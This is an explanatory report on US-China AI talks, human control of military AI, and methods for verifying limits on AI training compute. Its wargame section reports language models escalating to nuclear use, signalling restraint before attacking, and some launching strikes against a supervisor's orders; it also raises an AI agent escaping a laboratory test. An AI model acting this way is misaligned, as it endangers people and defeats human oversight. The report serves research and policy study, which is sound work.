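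The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng started a new one during trade negotiations in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said they had already held a first session and that the dialogue was part of economic and trade talks (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Its leaders are senior, but trade officials don't command either country's cyber or nuclear forces. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

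The US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents after Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, but the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference may not matter, since the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. But if officials took "SI incidents" literally, the channel might not cover the kinds of systems that caused the 2026 incidents.

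The American side has said more about the dialogue's purpose. Bessent suggested that it could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November, he added that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing as a topic. Chinese officials present the dialogue as a step towards UN-led global governance, an approach the Trump administration opposes.

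The channel is still largely undefined. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. By then the governments had promised prompt warnings but had published none of the details that would have helped in the ministry example.

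The Shenzhen meeting came days after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December was due to give them another chance to settle the details. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026), but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way (myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*).

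### What human control of force means

Human control of force means that people, not machines, decide when and how to use military force. In practice, this can mean that a person must approve a system's action beforehand, watches the system while it acts and can stop it, or knows enough about the system and the situation to judge whether the action is right.

A military can have human approval, supervision or understanding of an attack without having the other two. An officer who launches a group of drones and leaves them to choose targets for six hours has approved the operation but isn't supervising it. If an air-defence gun fires automatically unless its operator cancels, she is supervising it without approving each shot. Understanding is the hardest of the three to guarantee. If a system proposes 300 targets during a ten-hour shift, an officer who has to approve each one has an average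 of two minutes per target, which may not be enough to check the evidence.

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows why human approval alone is weak protection. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model, an AI system that generates text, to produce an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which relies on reporting by CNN. No machine had the authority to use force, and people were involved throughout, but they did not accurately understand the situation.

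Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, magnify their blind spots and speed up escalation. Even a president who kept sole authority over nuclear weapons might have little time to question what the systems reported.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle covers only the final decision, so it doesn't prevent AI from interpreting early-warning data or recommending a response. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times.

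The understanding of November 2026 appears broader, but it is known mainly from Bessent's account. In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes. He also put it more narrowly, saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version could cover a single drone strike, but the second might not.

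China's version is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

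Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different levels of autonomy. He would also ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on those systems or strategically important infrastructure. These rules would be more precise than "involvement", but even if a military followed them perfectly, an AI agent could still escape from a private laboratory's test. Human control of military systems therefore has to be combined with technical safety in the laboratories and a way to report failures.

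### Language models in simulated crises

None of these commitments clearly restricts the use of language models as advisers. Researchers have tested what such models might recommend by having them play national leaders in crisis wargames, which are simulated conflicts with set rules and a limited choice of actions.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models acted as decision-makers for different countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, sometimes with little warning.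 Xu and colleagues got similar results with 12 newer models in 2025. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The two could differ, so a model could signal restraint and then attack. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

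In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited war. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline. A test without a deadline could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in a real crisis.

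The 95% figure comes from only 21 games, which Payne designed as intense confrontations between nuclear powers, so it doesn't predict how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in real crises. The models may have treated the games as fiction or as contests to win, and newer models may behave differently. No humans played the same games, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The results are better evidence that models can escalate in ways their users don't expect than of how often they would do so in practice. A military that wants to use a model as an adviser should test it under realistic deadlines and compare its advice with that of experienced officers who have the same information.

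## Finding and counting AI chips and data centres

An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI models should be easier to check than a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because training takes thousands of chips, which fill buildings, draw power and leave sales records. How much easier depends mainly on how low the limit is.

### Verification, monitoring, transparency and enforcement

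Monitoring means collecting information about what someone is doing, whether or not they have promised anything. Verification, in the arms-control sense, is narrower and means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. A satellite photograph of a building site is monitoring, and it becomes part of verification when there is a rule to compare it with, such as a duty to declare every data centre above a certain size.

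Transparency means that a state or company discloses information about itself. This helps verification only if others can test the information. Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Verification can succeed without enforcement, for instance if inspectors prove that a state is cheating but nobody responds.

Existing AI rules provide some transparency but very little verification. The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. An American executive order of October 2023 also required developers to report large training runs, until the new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical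 way to check them. A domestic regulator may be able to accept this because it can investigate and fine companies, but a rival government lacks those powers and would want to see evidence for itself.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of verifying an agreement about AI hardware into three tasks:

1. Keep declared sites within the rules, which requires checks on what their chips run.
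2. Track new chips, so that all of them go to declared sites.
3. Find existing chips at undeclared sites.

They consider the search for hidden chips the weakest part because it has no last resort: inspectors can't have a site switched off if they don't know it exists. The other two tasks do have one. If inspectors can't tell what the chips at a declared site are doing, they can insist that the operator switch them off. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both measures would be extremely expensive, but they would work.

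Tracking new chips makes hidden ones easier to find, because if every new chip goes to a declared site, inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies can make them. But they assume that each country's authorities do their part properly, and they don't model how the United States and China would check each other. A real agreement would have to settle, for example, whether American inspectors could enter the factories that make Huawei's chips.

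### Following the sales records

Sales records account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixed group of other owners. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, this group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Most of them are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

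The 20.2 million may be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If the 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents, the missing million could be a much smaller number of newer, faster chips.

Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show which country chips are in or who uses them. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the laboratory that trains models on them. The figure for China also omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

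Inspectors working under a treaty would have better records than an outside institute such as Epoch AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, argues that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This is convincing for chips from Nvidia, which sells worldwide, but less so for a state that can order chips from its own factories and keep the records secret.

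The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China, acting together, could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, more than all but a few of the world's data centres hold. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. For a competent effort that began a year before a deal, the group's 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4%. Even 0.1% of today's stock would be 20,000 H100-equivalents. The group says its uncertainty about covert projects is substantial.

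### Looking for data centres from above

Satellite images can reveal the data centres that house AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. In one case, Epoch AI knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

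When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million chips. By 3 December 2026, it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The list began with 13 American sites and now has 99. This coverage is impressive for a small institute that uses mostly public information, but it mainly shows how many sites an outsider can catalogue when their owners aren't hiding them. Companies announce many of these projects, and local governments publish their permits. Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW), which together could hold a lot of compute.

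To find out how large a data centre must be to show up in satellite images, Koopmanschap and Barten use a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to classify images by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW, which is roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to locate the cut-off precisely, but cooling needs give a reason to expect one at about this size. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off so much heat that it usually needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

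Including smaller data centres also greatly increases the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide (a 70% interval) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range was probably too low even then, since it left out some corporate and Chinese sites, and companies have built many more since. On these estimates, a team inspecting ten sites a week would need eight months to two and a half years to visit every site above 10 MW, and 19 to 58 years to visit every site above 0.1 MW.

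Most of these sites have nothing to do with frontier AI. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Inspectors would have to use sales records to narrow the list before visiting any sites.

### Estimating how many chips a site holds

After finding a data centre, analysts can estimate its computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates how much heat each can remove, and works out how much power the computers inside could draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Other estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

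Converting power into compute adds uncertainty, because some chips do much more computing than others with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and uses 1,246 MW for computing, which is about 1,180 H100-equivalents per MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists a Chinese site with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or about 480 per MW. An inspector who knew only that a site drew 100 MW could therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of about two and a half.

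More efficient chips also make small sites more dangerous. Satellites detect the equipment that handles power and heat, not the computing itself. If new chips performed twice as many operations per unit of electricity, a site just too small for Clymer's classifier to detect could hold twice as much compute.

### What concealment does to these estimates

The detection figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site, and concealment lowers the odds of detection at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 for visible sites rests on a single public analysis, the test of Clymer's classifier. That test shows that sites of this size can be detected, but leaves open whether smaller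 ones can be. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, and have good reason to keep that ability secret.

Combining methods should make hidden data centres easier to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests pairing satellite images with inspections of suspect sites and with information from the companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and supplier records each had a 40% chance of revealing a hidden site. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one revealed it would be 78%. But a state that had worked to defeat one method would probably have prepared for the others too, so the combined chance would be lower.

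An informant doesn't depend on the size of a cooling plant. But smaller sites employ fewer people, so there are fewer who might talk.

### What a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could do

Suppose a state hides 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the developers achieve 40% of it. The cluster performs:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

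This calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, for which the H100 is about twice as fast. If the developers still achieved 40% of peak speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. At 16-bit precision, the hidden cluster would need about four years to do that much computation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider hard to rule out, would need less than five months.

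Whether the smaller cluster matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, four of which would ban training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues set that limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷. The table uses the same assumptions as the example above and allows one kilowatt per chip.

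| Limit on training (FLOP) | Time 10,000 H100s need to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Power those H100s need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 320,000 | 320 MW |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be the easiest to verify, because breaking it in 90 days would take one of the largest data centres in the world. But training Grok 4 would have been well within that limit. A limit of 10²⁴ would forbid far more, but a violator would need only 0.3 MW of power, less than the smallest site that the classifier missed. Cheating is even easier over a longer period, since about 800 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

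Scher and colleagues would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a group that small, so their plan depends almost entirely on sales records, inspections and people who report violations.

### Why a sensible limit falls over time

A limit that is safe when governments sign an agreement may be too high a few years later, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that these improvements halve the compute required each year. After four years, a developer could match a model that once took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with about 3 × 10²⁵, which the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform in 90 days. If the compute required halved every eight months, this would take less than three years.

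Developers can also start with the weights of a strong model, either stolen or openly released, and give it new abilities with much less compute than it took to create. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this further training. On the assumptions above, about 32 H100s could reach that limit in 90 days.

Distributed training also makes the search harder. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights, so developers have usually put them in one place with very fast connections. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the data separate sites must exchange by a factor of about 100. If such methods work for frontier models, developers will be able to replace one large data centre with several smaller ones. An agreement can still limit the total compute used to train a model, but to enforce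 it, inspectors would have to find sites that use far less than 10 MW.

Spreading the work across several sites has a drawback for a cheat, because discovery of any one site could expose the whole project. If each of ten sites had a 10% chance of discovery, independently of the others, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the sites were so small that each had only a 2% chance of discovery, that chance would fall to 18%.

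If governments leave the limit where it is, it gradually stops covering dangerous models, but if they lower it, they have to search for sites that current methods can't reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how fast either trend is moving, so they can't say how long verification would remain practical. They suggest that restricting research might slow the fall in the compute required, but those restrictions would need verification too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify them, some of which are also ways to find covert projects.

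### How far chips resemble fissile material

Many proposals for AI agreements borrow from nuclear arms control, treating chips like fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Ansari argues that compute suits regulation because outsiders can detect the infrastructure it requires, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the amount used can be quantified. The comparison has a sound basis because fissile material broadly shares these traits. It also comes from a few very expensive facilities that inspectors can watch.

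Nuclear inspections also show that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't make its seals and cameras tamper-proof, but it can make tampering likely to show. Ansari recommends the same standard for equipment that monitors chips. IAEA inspectors also compare facilities with their declared designs, and Baker and colleagues would adapt this practice to check data centres for hidden rooms full of chips.

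The analogy between AI chips and nuclear material is weakest on how much is needed to pose a danger. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics prevents that amount from falling very far. There is no known minimum for the number of chips needed for a dangerous model. Chips are also less interchangeable than plutonium, because two with the same rating in H100-equivalents may not be equally useful.

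AI chips are also harder to control than weapons-grade nuclear material because they have many commercial uses. Few businesses need weapons-grade material, so an unexplained stock of it is suspicious in itself. Millions of AI chips run search engines, advertising and office software, and a company that owns 10,000 of them may be hiding only trade secrets. Each bomb also needs its own supply of material, whereas anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them. Finding a hidden cluster after it has trained a model therefore doesn't undo the violation.

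Chips fail or become outdated within years, which helps inspectors. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock can remain a threat for generations. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a hidden cluster would fall steadily further behind the declared ones. However, better algorithms would let its old chips do more, so it might still become more dangerous in absolute terms unless the agreement also slowed research.

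## Checking what chips compute and what models can do

Inspectors who have found every large data centre still don't know what the chips inside are doing. The same chips could train a forbidden model, run a permitted one for millions of customers, or forecast the weather. A developer could prove what it had done by handing over its code, data and model weights, but these are its most valuable secrets, and few governments would let a rival see them. Inspectors therefore need a way to check what a developer says it computed without seeing those secrets.

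### Checking a training record

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme for doing this. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme depends on hashes. A hash, like the checksum that Alice attached to her message, is a short number computed from a larger set of data, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from a hash or find other data with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash of a file without revealing its contents, and the inspector can later detect whether the developer has substituted a different file.

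The scheme works as follows:

1. Each chip runs firmware, the basic software that controls it, which its manufacturer has approved. At random moments the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and computes a hash of the copy. The developer keeps the copy, and the chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. The inspector receives only hashes of these.
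3. The inspector picks chips at random, compares their serial numbers with a registry, looks for signs of tampering, and reads the stored hashes. If the developer doesn't want inspectors in its data centre, it can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. For each stored hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them. It loads these into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
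5. The cluster reruns short segments of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. If the transcript holds up, programs in the cluster check it against the agreed rules and report only whether the developer complied.

In step 5, the inspector accepts the segment if the distance ‖*W* − *W*′‖ between the recorded checkpoint *W* and the rerun's result *W*′ is below an agreed tolerance. The inspector can't require an exact match, because small hardware errors make two runs of the same training drift apart.

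Rerunning a sample takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. An inspector who reruns 20 segments at random repeats 2% of the computing but has an 88% chance of picking at least one false segment. Inspectors could use the same transcript to verify compliance with many kinds of rules by checking the total compute, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, or how well the finished model performed on an agreed test.

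All of this assumes that inspectors can tell a false segment from a true one by rerunning it, and nobody has yet shown that they reliably can. The closest existing method, called proof of learning, relies on rules of thumb, and researchers have produced false records that passed its original checks. A treaty would need a stronger method, since a state might spend more on deceiving inspectors than on the training itself. Shavit leaves this as an open problem but suggests two partial remedies. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, and developers could submit hashes of their data and settings before training starts. Submitting hashes in advance is hard with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data doesn't exist yet. Laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this gap matters more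 than it did in 2023.

The scheme also has to exempt some chips, because climate modelling and other scientific work use the same hardware and Shavit knows of no simple way for firmware to tell such work from training. Until someone finds one, inspectors could give assurances only about the chips that a developer allowed them to monitor.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Random sampling works because a large training run has to use many chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s, and each records a snapshot every ten days on average. An agreement limits training to 10²⁵ FLOP. Snapshots from before the limit prove nothing, since the developer might have stopped in time, so consider a run that goes a further 10²⁵ FLOP past the limit over 30 days. Even at full speed, this takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. Each has a 95% chance of recording at least one snapshot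 in that time. A chip picked at random therefore has a chance *q* of about 3.7% of holding evidence, and to catch the violation with probability *p*, the number of chips to inspect is at least:

log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

Inspectors would have to check 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of detection. They would need to check only six if the limit were 10²⁶, but 627 if it were 10²⁴. A lower limit means much more work, as it does in the search for hidden data centres, but here the work stays manageable.

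Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to cover the whole world. For a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The assumed stock equals 30 million H100-equivalents, about twice what Epoch AI counted in January 2026, so the estimate isn't yet out of date. But lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the number of inspectors to more than 2,000.

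### Combining several kinds of check

No single method is reliable enough for a treaty between rivals, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Two use equipment outside the chips and three rely on people. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so they can serve as backups for each other.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | States must trust the chips' makers, and may have to replace old chips |
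| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun samples | Analysts can't yet convert the readings reliably |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
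| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Other states can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions: whether developers' declarations are accurate, whether the declared work complies with the rules, whether undeclared work is being done at known data centres, and whether there are hidden data centres. A violator needs to escape detection on only one of these, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a false declaration, or 87.5% together, but only one check, with a 30% chance, would reveal undeclared work at a known site. Adding a similar fourth check on declarations would raise the first figure to 94%, but a violator who chose to do undeclared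 work at a known site would still have only about a 30% chance of being caught.

The sensors help most with detecting undeclared work at a known site. If inspectors can estimate the site's total computing, they can subtract the work they have verified to find how much is unexplained. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier example performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. If the estimate is accurate to within 10%, up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could remain unexplained. That is well below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP but three times a limit of 10²⁴, so the accuracy required depends on the limit being enforced.

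*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* groups its methods by what an agreement needs to establish, such as where chips are or whether a site is training a large model. The methods include on-chip, off-chip and human checks. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace missing technology. For example, if chips can't report their location securely, an inspector can visit the building and count them. They expect that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes, with offers of asylum for people who report violations, in less than a year, while most of the technical methods need years of research.

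One of their more promising off-chip ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. A full set of training updates for a model with 10 billion weights takes about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a page of text takes a few kilobytes. Each group could therefore answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Progress in distributed training weakens this approach. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

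### Chips that limit their own use

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. Shavit's firmware only reports on use, while offline licensing also limits it. Under offline licensing, a chip works normally only while it holds a valid licence, which is a short digital message signed by a regulator. The owner can load the licence without connecting the chip to the internet. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. In one RAND design that Ansari describes, performance would fall to 1% of normal.

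A licence can cap how much computing a chip does without revealing anything about the work. An H100 running at full speed for 30 days performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a regulator licensed 3,000 of them for that amount each, together they could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The circuits needed to enforce this can be small. A design by Petrie would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

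Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more ambitious proposal, would place a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure to monitor all the instructions and data that pass in or out. The processor could count operations, save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. It would erase its secret keys if someone opened the enclosure. Governments would not have to settle every rule before the chips are made, because the processor could run different checks. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chips down.

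Many governments would object to either mechanism if a rival held the keys, since the rival could then shut down their AI industry. The designers of the guarantee processor suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. That would reduce the power of any one state, but it could also leave a country's chips idle while the other governments disagreed about approval.

### Checking where a chip is

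Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. A circle with a radius of 1,500 km around it includes Malaysia and parts of Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, so the reply doesn't show which country the chip is in. But mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be there, which may be all that matters for an export rule. A server closer to the chip would narrow the area, since a round trip of 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 km of the server.

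A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location. A 30-millisecond round trip would allow a distance of up to 4,500 km, but a nearby chip might take just as long to answer over a busy network. Even for the faster reply, the true distance is usually well under 1,000 km rather than 1,500 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A prudent inspector would still use the 1,500 km figure, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the network. The result also depends on keeping the chip's key secret, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

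According to research that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia already has something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software gathers data on the health and use of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip used for most AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company's tracking method combines such data with network delays to estimate where the chips are. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) says Reuters reported in December 2025 that the method could estimate which country a chip is in.

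Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that it can't disable a chip and thought it unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to show BIS, the export control agency, which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not give a starting date or say exactly how it will verify locations. It also notes that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since customers can rent it from abroad.

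The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia says the software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older H100 lacks this protection.

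### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari's survey of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table combines its ratings with later developments.

| Mechanism | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection, site power meters | Available now |
| Location checks by software | In commercial use, but unproven against a hostile state |
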